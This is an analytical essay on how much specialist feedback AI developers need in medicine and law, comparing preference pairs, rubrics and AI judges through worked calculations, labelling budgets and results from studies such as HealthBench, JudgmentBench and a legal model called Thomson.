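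Suppose that 60% of psychiatrists want a chatbot to state plainly that it is not a professional, and score an answer with a disclaimer 3 points above one without. The other 40% find disclaimers off-putting and score the same two answers the other way round. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 gives each psychiatrist a 95% chance of choosing their school's answer. The share of labels that favour the disclaimer is

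0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

and the reward model learns a gap of log(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. Everyone has a strong opinion, yet the reward model treats the two answers as nearly equal.

Training then greatly amplifies this small gap. With the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score / β). If β is 0.1 and the two answers started out equally likely, the one with the disclaimer becomes almost forty times likelier than the other. The chatbot then gives it about 97% of the time, so the 40% have almost no influence on what patients read. If β were 1, the chatbot would reproduce the 59% split, but it would also stay much closer to the starting model in every other way.

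A compromise can win too. Say the schools are equally large, and a third answer mentions in passing that the chatbot isn't a doctor.

| Answer | Score from psychiatrists who want disclaimers | Score from psychiatrists who dislike them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain disclaimer | 3 | 0 |
| Passing mention | 2 | 2 |
| No disclaimer | 0 | 3 |

The passing mention wins about 57% of its comparisons with each of the other two. With β at 0.1, the chatbot gives it 91% of the time, although no psychiatrist ranks it first. That may be a good result here, because everyone finds it tolerable. If both schools scored it 1 instead of 2, it would lose to both of the others.

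Developers can worsen the problem by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, because a six-to-four split then looks the same as unanimous agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models trained on pooled labels favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

The labels may not show that there is a split, because psychiatrists could also produce 59% if every one of them slightly preferred the disclaimer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not preference pairs alone. A laboratory should at least record who gave each label, since that would show whether the same few people always favour disclaimers.

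In a very small field, one person is enough to cause the problem. Imagine that five specialists each label a fifth of the pairs. One of them chooses the answer with a disclaimer 95% of the time, and the other four don't care about disclaimers, so they choose it half the time. The share that favours it is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59

which is the same as before, and with β at 0.1 the chatbot again gives disclaimers 97% of the time. One specialist's habit has become the chatbot's standard practice, and nobody disagreed strongly enough to stop it.

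Specialists rarely divide the work evenly. In the study by Gulshan and colleagues, the busiest grader labelled 62,508 photographs and the median grader labelled 2,021. If the specialist who habitually favours disclaimers labelled 60% of the pairs, the share in favour of disclaimers would rise to 77%.

Five specialists may also be unrepresentative of their field. If 18 of the 30 clinicians who treat a disease hold one view and 12 hold another, a random sample of five will favor the less common view about 30% of the time. Real recruitment is less random, because specialists recommend their colleagues and former students.

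### Ways of handling disagreement

A laboratory can first find out what kind of disagreement it has by showing each specialist some of the same answers again a few weeks later. If the specialists contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, as the ophthalmologists did, more opinions or better instructions should help. If each is consistent but they differ from one another, they are probably applying rival standards.

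Adjudication, in which specialists discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus, suits questions that have a correct answer. The specialists should first label independently, as those in the study by Krause and colleagues did, and the laboratory should keep these original labels. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the discussion uncovered an overlooked fact or the others deferred to the most senior person.

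Adjudication takes many hours of specialists' time. If three people each judge 1,000 preference pairs at five minutes a pair, that takes 250 hours. If they disagree on a fifth of the pairs and discuss each of those for ten minutes, they spend another 100 hours. If each specialist can give 50 hours a year, finishing within a year would take seven people, a quarter of the FOP experts. Adjudicating only 100 pairs for testing, and getting a single opinion on the other 900, would take 110 hours.

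Legal work poses an added difficulty because a good answer can often rest on several different authorities. Chen and colleagues report high agreement among the people who wrote and checked the reference answers for their legal research tests, and they credit this agreement to a set annotation process. Each reference answer separates the information a reply must contain from material that is merely helpful. That division could reduce disagreement in maritime law, where two lawyers might agree on the governing convention but cite different cases in support.

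When specialists hold conflicting standards, developers can train on the spread of opinions instead of the average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes distributional preference learning, a method by Siththaranjan and colleagues that gives each answer a range of scores. In the example with the 60% and the 40%, the answer with a plain disclaimer would have one cluster of scores near 3 and another near 0, so developers could see that its average is misleading. They could then prefer answers that no large group scores very low, or send the case to a person.

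*PAL* (2024) uses the ideal point, an idea from psychology in which each annotator has an imaginary perfect answer and prefers whichever real answer is closer to it. Developers can estimate these points from people's choices to see whether annotators form clusters, then fit a reward model to each cluster. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead learns a collection of reward functions without sorting annotators into groups beforehand.

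These methods preserve disagreement, but somebody still has to decide which answer the patient gets. They also can't recover opinions that nobody supplied. With five specialists, each person accounts for a fifth of the recorded opinions, and a view held by one clinician in ten may be missing.

Choosing a school openly is sometimes better. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis hotline could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach fits its purpose. The choice is harder for a general chatbot, because there is no way to tell in advance whether the next user is in danger or just curious about ways to cope with stress. Jafari and colleagues would like such a chatbot to detect signs of danger during the conversation and change its approach accordingly, but they regard this as an unsolved problem.

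## How much specialist feedback a model needs and in what form

Several medical projects have used far fewer judgments than the 33,000 in an InstructGPT-sized job. *HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) describes a model that writes reports on retinal images and was trained partly on 2,000 preference pairs from ophthalmologists. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), three internists chose among drafts of clinical notes. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' choices to train AI judges for psychiatry, and consulted the clinicians only where other AI judges disagreed.

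| Project | Who judged | What they judged | Result | Does it isolate the effect of the feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal reports, Wu and colleagues | Ophthalmologists | 2,000 pairs of answers | Reports with an unsupported claim fell from 24.4% to 22.2% | Yes, but without testing cheaper labels |
| Clinical notes, Wang and colleagues | Three internists | Best and worst of three drafts, for 147 consultations | Notes scored about as well as physicians' own | No |
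| Psychiatric AI judges, Yang and colleagues | Clinicians | Best of five AI ratings, in disputed cases | Agreement with experts rose from 0.879 to 0.944 | Yes, but without testing cheaper labels |
| CHUV's medical model | 241 clinicians | More than 12,500 evaluations | Improved on 11 measures | Only by comparison with the base version |

### What the feedback added

HalluciGuard-Eye measures the effect of specialist feedback most directly. Its developers left out one part of the training at a time and tested each reduced model on retinal photographs. Without the ophthalmologists' feedback, 24.4% of reports contained at least one unsupported claim, such as a lesion that wasn't there, compared with 22.2% for the full model. Repeat runs of the full model varied by about half a percentage point, so the difference is probably real.

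Other parts of the system mattered more. Leaving out earlier training on example answers raised the rate to 28.9%, and leaving out the knowledge graph, a database of medical facts that the model consults, raised it to 29.8%. The ophthalmologists' 2,000 labels, which would take 167 hours at five minutes each, refined a model that had already learned most of its task.

The measure is somewhat circular because it counted a claim as unsupported if it failed both an image-matching check and a knowledge-graph check, and HalluciGuard-Eye uses the same kinds of check to choose its answers. Five ophthalmologists scored the finished model's reports above those of three rivals, but they didn't score the version trained without feedback. Wu and colleagues also didn't train a version on labels from optometrists or crowd annotators, so the 2.2 points show the effect of the feedback stage but not how much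 of it came from the ophthalmologists' expertise.

The clinical-notes project is older and used Llama 2, which is very weak by current standards. Wang and colleagues first trained it on notes that a larger model had written. The internists then read three drafts of each section of a note, picked the best and the worst, and corrected small errors in the best one. Those corrections help when even the best draft has mistakes. After a round of training, the model wrote new drafts and the internists judged those too. Each note had two sections, so the internists made 588 choices if both rounds covered all 147 consultations.

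Three other physicians then compared the model's notes with notes by physicians, without knowing which were which. On readiness for use, the model's notes scored about 0.1 points higher out of 5 in the section on diagnosis and treatment, which is the harder one to write. They scored slightly lower on accuracy. The reviewers never saw notes the model wrote before the internists' feedback, so the only evidence of what the feedback added is that two of the three internists thought the notes contained fewer invented details after the first round.

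MentalHospital got more training data from each choice a specialist made. Yang and colleagues had 20 language models conduct 12,000 simulated psychiatric consultations, then had five leading models grade the results from 1 to 5 with written reasons. Where enough of the five agreed, their grades became training examples for smaller AI judges. Where they didn't, a clinician picked the grade and explanation that fitted best. If the grades were 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 and the clinician picked a 3, both 3s would count as better than each of the other three grades, giving six preference pairs.

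The clinicians' choices raised the AI judges' agreement with experts from 0.879 to 0.944, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Exact matches rose from 64% to 79%. The test included only items that three experts had scored identically, so it gives little evidence of how the judges handle answers that divide experts. Crowd annotators might also have been able to make many of the clinicians' choices. In one comparison, individual crowd annotators' agreement with the experts was 0.904, while the trained judge's was 0.926. The clinicians' choices improved only the judges and not the models that conducted the consultations.

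### Training on records instead of preferences

A hospital can avoid new labelling by training a model on decisions its doctors have already recorded. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) tried this with 8,201 patient records from one Chinese hospital. They trained a model to imitate the recorded decisions, together with explanations that another AI had written from examples by two expert physicians. They then trained a copy of this model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its decisions, such as the type of fertility treatment and the starting dose of a drug, matched the record.

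The copy did better on automatic tests. It chose the recorded treatment for 76.5% of patients, compared with 73.8% for the imitation model. Doctors then picked the best of three answers for each of 100 cases, without knowing where each answer came from.

| Source of the answer | Chosen as best | Reasoning, out of 5 | Feasibility, out of 5 | Invented or irrelevant content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
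| Imitation model | 51.2% | 4.17 | 4.21 | 18.6% |
| Reinforcement-learning copy | 26.2% | 4.08 | 4.09 | 15.0% |
| The hospital's original decision | 22.7% | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. They argue that the reward covered only the final decisions, so nothing kept the reasoning clear. That is plausible, but "paradox" is a strong word for the copy's lead, which averaged only 0.45 percentage points over the three main decisions. On a test set of about 820 patients, that is 11 decisions out of 2,460, which could easily be chance. The model the doctors preferred also produced more invented or irrelevant content, so their preference doesn't prove it was safer.

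The study can't show whether doctors' preferences would have made a better reward, because nobody trained a model on them. The preference pairs for the DPO version also came from the records, with the hospital's decision always labeled better than the imitation model's answer. With DPO, the share of initial diagnoses that fully matched the record fell from 16.1% to 4.6%. Liu and colleagues think the long answers diluted the training signal. Another possibility is that many of the labels were wrong, since doctors who didn't know which answer was which chose the imitation model's more than twice as often as the hospital's. The labels may have been better in the DPO pairs, though, because most of those came from cases where the model had disagreed with the record. A specialist could have checked 100 of these automatic labels in about eight hours.

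### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, compared preference pairs with rubrics, using the same specialists and tasks for both. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, including 11 from two large American firms that donated the lawyers' time. The 30 tasks came from commercial practice and included rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and finding the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger.

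For each task, Yang and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write 50 answers at each of three levels of quality, excellent, good and intermediate. A lawyer saw one answer from each level. From task to task, the lawyer alternated between scoring the three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task and comparing them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours.

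| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favoured the intended level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the lawyers' combined judgments put the three levels in the intended order, and −1 means that they reversed it. The lawyers would get a mean of about 0.908 if they ordered the levels correctly on 25 tasks and swapped two neighbouring levels on the other five. The rubrics' 0.150 indicates almost no relationship with the intended order.

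For training, the gap between 66.9% and 54.2% is more useful than the rank correlation, which pools everyone's judgments on a task, about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each lawyer is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap from about 13 percentage points to about 29, but a laboratory that buys one label per pair gets only the 13-point advantage.

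Much of that advantage came from length. Prompts for better work produced longer answers, so the answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues then had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. The excellent answers won 43.7% of the altered pairs, compared with 70.3% of the original pairs.

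Suppose that being longer adds L to the excellent answer's chance of winning, being shorter subtracts the same L, and all its other qualities add Q. Then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference, and with length balanced they would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time. This is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The estimate also assumes that the rewriting changed only length. Some of the longer answers may really have been better, because extra words can contain extra analysis.

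Skimming may explain some of the speed. In half of the original pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, but a person can read only about 460 words in 1.92 minutes. The lawyers saw each answer in two pairs, so they didn't have to read it in full both times, but many can't have read all three answers closely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer, may have saved time.

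### What prompted quality levels can't show

JudgmentBench orders its answers by the quality each prompt asked for, which may not match their actual quality. The prompt for an "excellent" answer asked for deeper analysis, closer attention to wording, fuller coverage, clearer reasoning, firmer judgment and more nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the resulting differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. Neither check shows that the excellent answer would have served a client better.

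The prompts also raised all six qualities together, whereas real advice is often strong in one respect and weak in another, for example thorough but unclear. A lawyer who noticed only that an answer sounded more sophisticated would have done well in this test but might judge real advice badly.

The design may have put the rubrics at a disadvantage, because they may have measured things that the prompts barely changed. If a rubric gives credit for finding every provision that a change of control would trigger, a plain answer that finds them all deserves full marks, however little nuance it has. In a salvage claim, whether the advice mentions the deadline for suing could matter more than all six qualities. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

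I don't expect the same 0.908 in maritime law, but the cost advantage of comparisons is harder to dismiss. A laboratory could keep most of it by matching the lengths of the two answers and asking specialists to note any serious error separately. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgment, so the choice for training also depends on how well rubrics work as rewards.

### Choosing what to ask and whom

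*Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (Wu, Moraffah and colleagues, 2025) studies how to spend a fixed sum on experts who differ in knowledge and price. The experts answered questions instead of judging a model's answers, but a laboratory buying preference pairs faces much the same problem.

Their method first estimates who can answer what. If a question comes from a scientist's own paper, the scientist counts as qualified. Everyone else counts as unknown, not unqualified, because people often know subjects they haven't published on. A program then learns to choose batches of questions and experts by trying to maximise

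improvement in the model × variety of the questions / cost

The variety term is there because two good questions can draw out the same knowledge. A model probably learns less from an ophthalmologist's tenth label on sudden floaters than from the first label on a chemical burn.

Wu and colleagues tested this on recent biomedical questions that Llama 2 couldn't answer. With $100 to spend on simulated experts, the model got 16.7% correct using their method, 11.7% using the best rival method and 6.7% using random choices, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. With five real researchers, four of them PhD students, the figures were 15.2%, 12.5% and 7.5%. In both tests, careful choices led to at least twice the accuracy of random ones on the same budget.

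The $100 budget is unrealistically low because the simulated experts charged only 10 to 50 cents an answer. A specialist who earns $500 an hour makes 50 cents in less than four seconds. The $100 covered between 200 and 1,000 answers, which would cost between $3,000 and $15,000 at five minutes each and $180 an hour.

A simple calculation shows when a specialist is worth the higher price. If a label is right with probability p, the information it carries, in bits, is

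1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A label that picks the better of two answers carries one bit of information if it is always right and none if it is random. In the earlier invented example, an ophthalmologist picked the better answer 95% of the time and a family doctor 82%, so their labels carry 0.71 and 0.32 bits. At $500 and $180 an hour, five minutes of their time costs $42 and $15, so the family doctor provides slightly more information per dollar. On a narrower question, where the family doctor is right only 60% of the time, the family doctor's label carries 0.03 bits. If the ophthalmologist's label still carries 0.71, the ophthalmologist provides about nine times as much information per dollar. These comparisons hold only if errors are independent.

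Concentrating on hard cases has its own risks. For the extra training in the infertility study, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,678 cases, including 628 of types the model often confused and 50 hand-picked from two difficult categories. The reinforcement-learning copy then recognised about 10 of the 16 test patients whose records called for embryo testing for a single-gene disease, up from 7. But for the standard form of sperm injection, it fell from about 61 of 96 patients to 52. It also went from one correct patient in 16 to none on a rare combination of treatments, which was one of the two hand-picked categories, perhaps because the 25 good examples it was given were too few.

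MentalHospital's clinicians saw only the disputed cases, so they had no chance to correct errors that the AI judges shared.

### When more labels stop helping

These projects give only hints about how quickly returns fall. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, improvement levelled off beyond $100, although the model was still failing on more than four-fifths of the questions and so had room to improve. The plateau may have been due to the model, which was small and old, or to the training method. Wang and colleagues stopped after two rounds because labelling took so long, but they recommend that future projects continue until the results stop improving.

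Basic statistics gives some reason to expect diminishing returns from collecting more labels on the same question. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often ophthalmologists prefer same-day advice for a particular complaint. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 relevant labels, 5 points with 400, and 2.5 points with 1,600. A reward model applies what it learns from one question to similar ones, so its progress won't follow this pattern exactly. Still, a specialist's next hour is usually better spent on a complaint that the data doesn't yet cover.

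A laboratory can also estimate how much more feedback would help before buying any. It could train separate copies of a model on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of its existing pairs, and test them all against the same set of specialist labels. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 pairs barely improves the results, another 2,000 of the same kind probably won't help much either.

### Working out a budget

The number of hours a project needs is

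specialist-hours = pairs × labels per pair × minutes per label / 60

and the cost is that number times the hourly rate.

A labeling budget depends on the mean time per label, which slow judgments pull above the median. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, but the 3,013 judgments counted in their 242 hours averaged 4.8 minutes each, longer than the median for either method. Five minutes is therefore a cautious allowance for a comparison, and two minutes is probably too little for long answers.

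| Plan | Labels | Minutes per label | Specialist-hours | Cost at $180 an hour | Cost at $500 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 pairs, one label each | 1,000 | 5 | 83 | $15,000 | $42,000 |
| 2,000 pairs, one label each, judged quickly | 2,000 | 2 | 67 | $12,000 | $33,000 |
| 2,000 pairs, one label each | 2,000 | 5 | 167 | $30,000 | $83,000 |
| 2,000 pairs with one label, plus 200 test pairs with three | 2,600 | 5 | 217 | $39,000 | $108,000 |
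| 2,000 pairs, three labels each | 6,000 | 5 | 500 | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| 33,000 pairs, one label each | 33,000 | 5 | 2,750 | $495,000 | $1,375,000 |

The 217-hour plan, which collects second opinions only for the test set, is probably the best use of specialists' time where they mostly agree. At 50 hours per specialist a year, it takes five people, a tiny share of American clinical geneticists but nearly a fifth of the 28 FOP experts. Where specialists follow rival schools of thought, the 500-hour plan is safer and takes ten people.

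Hourly rates can affect the cost of feedback as much as the number of pairs does. Yang and colleagues valued the time of the law-firm lawyers in JudgmentBench at $1,000 an hour and that of the other lawyers at $125, for a total of about $48,500. These figures imply that the 11 law-firm lawyers gave only about 21 of the 242 hours but accounted for 43% of the total value. The 217-hour plan would cost $217,000 at the higher rate and about $27,000 at the lower one.

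The table leaves out the time that specialists spend writing questions, learning the instructions and settling disputes. It also counts only one round of labels, although a laboratory might want fresh preference pairs for each new model. Three generations at 217 hours each would take 650 hours. That is still feasible in clinical genetics, but for FOP it would take all the hours that 13 experts, almost half of the total, could give in a year.

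## Whether rubrics and AI judges can extend specialist judgment

Rubrics can carry over from one model to the next, which would help a field as small as FOP. But reusing them saves specialists' time only if an AI judge marks answers much as a specialist would, and keeps doing so while a model trains on the judge's scores.

### From criteria to a reward

To turn a specialist's rubric into a reward, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the developers calculate

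score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a third answer, C, tells the patient with flashes and floaters in plain words to have the eye examined today and to treat a spreading shadow or curtain as an emergency, but also suggests eye drops for the floaters in the meantime. Under the earlier rubric, C earns 5 points for the same-day examination, 3 for the curtain warning and 1 for plain language, and loses 2 for the drops. It scores 7/9, or 0.78.

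Chen and colleagues used a common form of reinforcement learning for Thomson, in which each answer is judged against others to the same question. The developers subtract the group's average score from the answer's score and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If the model also writes answer D, which advises a same-day examination but in heavy jargon, the four answers compare as follows.

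| Answer | Points | Score | Relative to the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: wait a few weeks | 1 | 0.11 | −1.65 |
| B: same-day examination | 6 | 0.67 | +0.55 |
| C: same-day examination, curtain warning, eye drops | 7 | 0.78 | +0.99 |
| D: same-day examination, in jargon | 5 | 0.56 | +0.11 |

Training makes answers with positive figures more likely and answers with negative figures less likely. The model then writes new answers, the judge marks them, and the process repeats without the ophthalmologist.

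Answer C gets the biggest boost despite the useless drops, because the curtain warning gains more points than the drops lose. A weighted sum always allows points gained on one criterion to offset points lost on another. Specialists can also waste time without noticing by writing a criterion that every answer already meets, which adds nothing to training. If every answer gets the same score, the differences from the average are all zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

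### Criteria from physicians and from machines

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), the best-known collection of medical rubrics, contains 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation and 185 per physician. If each conversation took half an hour, the work took 2,500 hours, almost as much as an InstructGPT-sized labelling job. When physicians marked the same answers as OpenAI's AI grader, GPT-4.1, the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. HealthBench covers general health advice, so this is only modest evidence of how well an AI judge would do in a narrow field.

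HealthBench's criteria also fit only its own conversations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, built RubricsTree, a more reusable set of over 100 yes-or-no criteria for personal health advice. A panel led by an experienced physician developed the criteria while reviewing 4,000 real questions. The criteria sit at the ends of a tree that branches from broad abilities into narrower topics. For each question, a language model follows only the branches that apply.

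Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it, so nobody sets the weights by hand. If the tree splits into two abilities, one ability into four topics and one of those topics into five criteria, each of the five criteria carries 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5, or a fortieth of the total. This saves specialists' time, but it makes a criterion's weight depend on how many neighbours it has instead of how much harm a failure would do. A criterion that checks for advice to go to hospital would lose half its weight if the panel doubled the number of criteria under the same topic.

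Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree's scores with those of six experts who had not helped to build it. The intraclass correlation was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an existing method that grades answers on general principles. Kappa for individual criteria was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for the existing method. RubricsTree's kappa was 1.000 for questions about users' health data and 0.657 for questions that asked for an explanation. These figures suggest that an AI judge can apply narrow yes-or-no criteria well, but they don't show that the panel chose the right criteria.

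As a training reward, RubricsTree raised Qwen models' HealthBench scores by up to 66.7%, a relative gain that could mean a rise from 30 points to 50 or from 12 to 20. Other physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, which makes the result more convincing than a test on RubricsTree's own list would be. Gemini and GPT-5.4 models gained between 18.6% and 66.4% without training when the researchers gave them the criteria as instructions or used the criteria to improve their answers. These ranges aren't directly comparable because the models differ. Still, a laboratory with a few pages of criteria from an ophthalmologist should probably try them in the model's instructions before paying for reinforcement learning.

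*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to draft a rubric for each medical question. Medical professionals corrected a batch of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples for the next round of drafting. Eventually 96.4% of the drafts passed the experts' inspection. At five minutes a rubric, correcting a batch takes about 42 hours, so a few batches take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch for a dataset of 50,000 preference items.

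GPT-4.1 then marked the answers, and its marks matched the experts' 93.2% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, it would match the experts on every criterion for only 49% of answers marked on ten criteria. Many of the errors would be on minor criteria and barely change the score, but a wrong mark on the same-day examination criterion could reverse the order of two answers.

Geng and colleagues used physicians more heavily for testing. Licensed physicians checked answers to 795 separate questions against each question's rubric, with a weighted kappa of 0.88. On this test, training improved a small Qwen model's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its compliance with safety criteria by 21.7%, though only 230 of the test's 5,505 comparisons on individual criteria concerned safety. The test's rubrics came from the same process as the training rubrics, so the gains partly show that the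 model learned to satisfy that style of rubric. The trained model also performed comparably to leading models on UltraMedical, an outside benchmark, which is better evidence that it learned something more general.

### Thomson: a company with its own lawyers

Thomson Reuters has its own legal experts and access to large legal and news databases, so it could involve specialists at nearly every stage. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that already performed well, and improved it over about three months.

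Chen and colleagues had experts write questions they would ask an AI at work, with very little instruction. The experts wrote only about their own field, only when they had a clear idea of the right answer, and without help from a chatbot. When the researchers mapped these questions against public training data, the questions formed a dense cluster in a region that the public data barely covered. Public data apparently includes few of the everyday requests that experts make.

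Each research question then produced many training examples. To answer a question, a model writes one or two plans, makes about 17 decisions about what to look up, and writes many summaries and a final report. Chen and colleagues stopped this process at individual steps, had several models continue from the same point, and paired a better continuation with a worse one. The experts didn't judge most of these pairs. For plans and research decisions, the "better" continuation could be the one from the stronger model. For summaries and reports, an AI judge chose the one with more support in the source documents.

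To make its AI judge agree with experts, one test of legal answers has the judge check each claim against an expert's reference answer, then separately check whether the answer covers everything the reference treats as essential. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings of four experienced legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a single overall mark from an AI judge. Experts who audited the automatically extracted criteria revised only 12% of them, so the specialists had to write reference answers but not rubrics.

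An AI judge can also give the same answer different scores at different times. Chen and colleagues measured this by having the judge score each answer several times. If scores for different answers to a question have a variance of 0.05, and repeated scores for the same answer have a variance of 0.04, only 0.01 reflects real differences between answers. Most of what the model learned would then be noise. This check can reject bad judges without using specialists, but it can't identify good ones, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass easily.

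In a blind study, 35 attorney editors compared Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on 3,035 tasks they had written. They preferred Thomson in 53% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the other system, and preferred the other system in 29% to 33%. On legal tasks, Thomson's lead was largest for completeness, at 5.1 to 9.5 points out of 100. For legal soundness, Thomson scored between 1.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher than the other systems.

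These results don't isolate what the experts' data contributed. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had the open web. When Chen and colleagues compared the full system with a version that could search only Reuters news, editors preferred the full system on 57% of legal tasks and the reduced one on 24%. That gap is about as large as Thomson's lead over its rivals, so the legal databases could account for much of its success.

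A comparison with the original Qwen model is more informative because both models had the same tools. Thomson averaged 78.4 on legal benchmarks, compared with 73.3 for Qwen. In legal research reports, coverage of the experts' rubric items rose from 0.82 to 0.87, but factual support fell from 0.85 to 0.83. In tax, coverage rose from 0.63 to 0.75 and factual support fell from 0.83 to 0.80. An early stage of training, meant to change the model's values, had lowered both coverage and factual support, so later stages had to make up for the drop.

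Computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, suppliers and earlier experiments, and much of that paid for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. If 5% of the total went to experts at $500 an hour, it paid for 4,000 hours, more than the InstructGPT-sized job would take. Thomson's project is good evidence that a company can build on specialist judgment in a large profession, but much weaker evidence that a few dozen hours of that judgment would be enough.

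### How well AI judges agree with specialists

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges in medicine. It compared three measures of agreement between judges and experts across the studies that reported them.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage agreement | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
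| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

A median kappa of 0.78 counts as substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale but moderate on McHugh's. The median may overstate how well AI judges perform in general, since researchers whose judge did badly have less reason to publish their kappa.

The task seems to affect agreement more than how new the judge is. The lowest agreement, 66%, came from GPT-5.2, which decided whether pairs of biomedical terms matched exactly, broadly, narrowly or not at all. The highest came from a panel of four older models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Judges generally did worse on counselling, where specialists also find it hard to agree.

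One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreement with at least one expert is a very lenient standard. Suppose three experts label answers as safe or unsafe and split two to one on half of them. Either label matches at least one expert on those answers, so a judge that chose at random would agree with at least one expert 75% of the time and with the majority 50% of the time. The real judge may have had more than two labels to choose from, in which case it did better than chance, but the 83% is still weak evidence that a laboratory could trust it.

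Judges can also do well on ordinary material but miss subtle errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked intact medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. A specialist would be most useful for spotting those errors. Li and colleagues also describe judges that mistook fluent writing for accuracy, tidy organisation for completeness and a confident tone for professional credibility. A judge from the same family as the model it is marking may share that model's gaps in knowledge and miss its mistakes.

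An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of whose judgment an AI judge follows without a specialist's criteria. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and lay people recruited online judged the same pairs.

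| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4's judgments were closer to lay people's than to the experts'. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers had trained such models mostly on lay people's preferences. Telling the judge to act as an expert helped by only four percentage points. In the written explanations, GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client. GPT-4 also failed to flag advice that experts called harmful, such as telling someone they probably have a condition based on a couple of vague symptoms. Turning both objections into criteria would probably work better than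 telling the judge to act as an expert, and a psychologist could do it in a few minutes.

Developers also use reward models in place of people. In the Thomson project, Chen and colleagues sampled several answers to open-ended questions and had reward models pick the best. The models' scores were so weakly related to answer quality that their picks were close to random. Those picks achieved about 15% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought, while having the language model merge the answers into a new one achieved about 40%.

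### Which answers specialists should check

Before relying on an AI judge, a laboratory needs specialists to label some of the answers the judge has scored. *Metric Match*, by Unell and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate the judge's reliability accurately from fewer labels. Several other AI models first score all the answers. A program then draws 20 random sets of, for example, 25 answers and calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models on each set. It picks the set whose level of agreement is closest to the level across all the answers, and specialists label only that set.

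In tests on 15 sets of human ratings, this method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with choosing answers at random, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, 25 labels gave the same accuracy as 50 chosen at random. At five minutes a label and $500 an hour, that saves about two hours of a specialist's time, or about $1,040.

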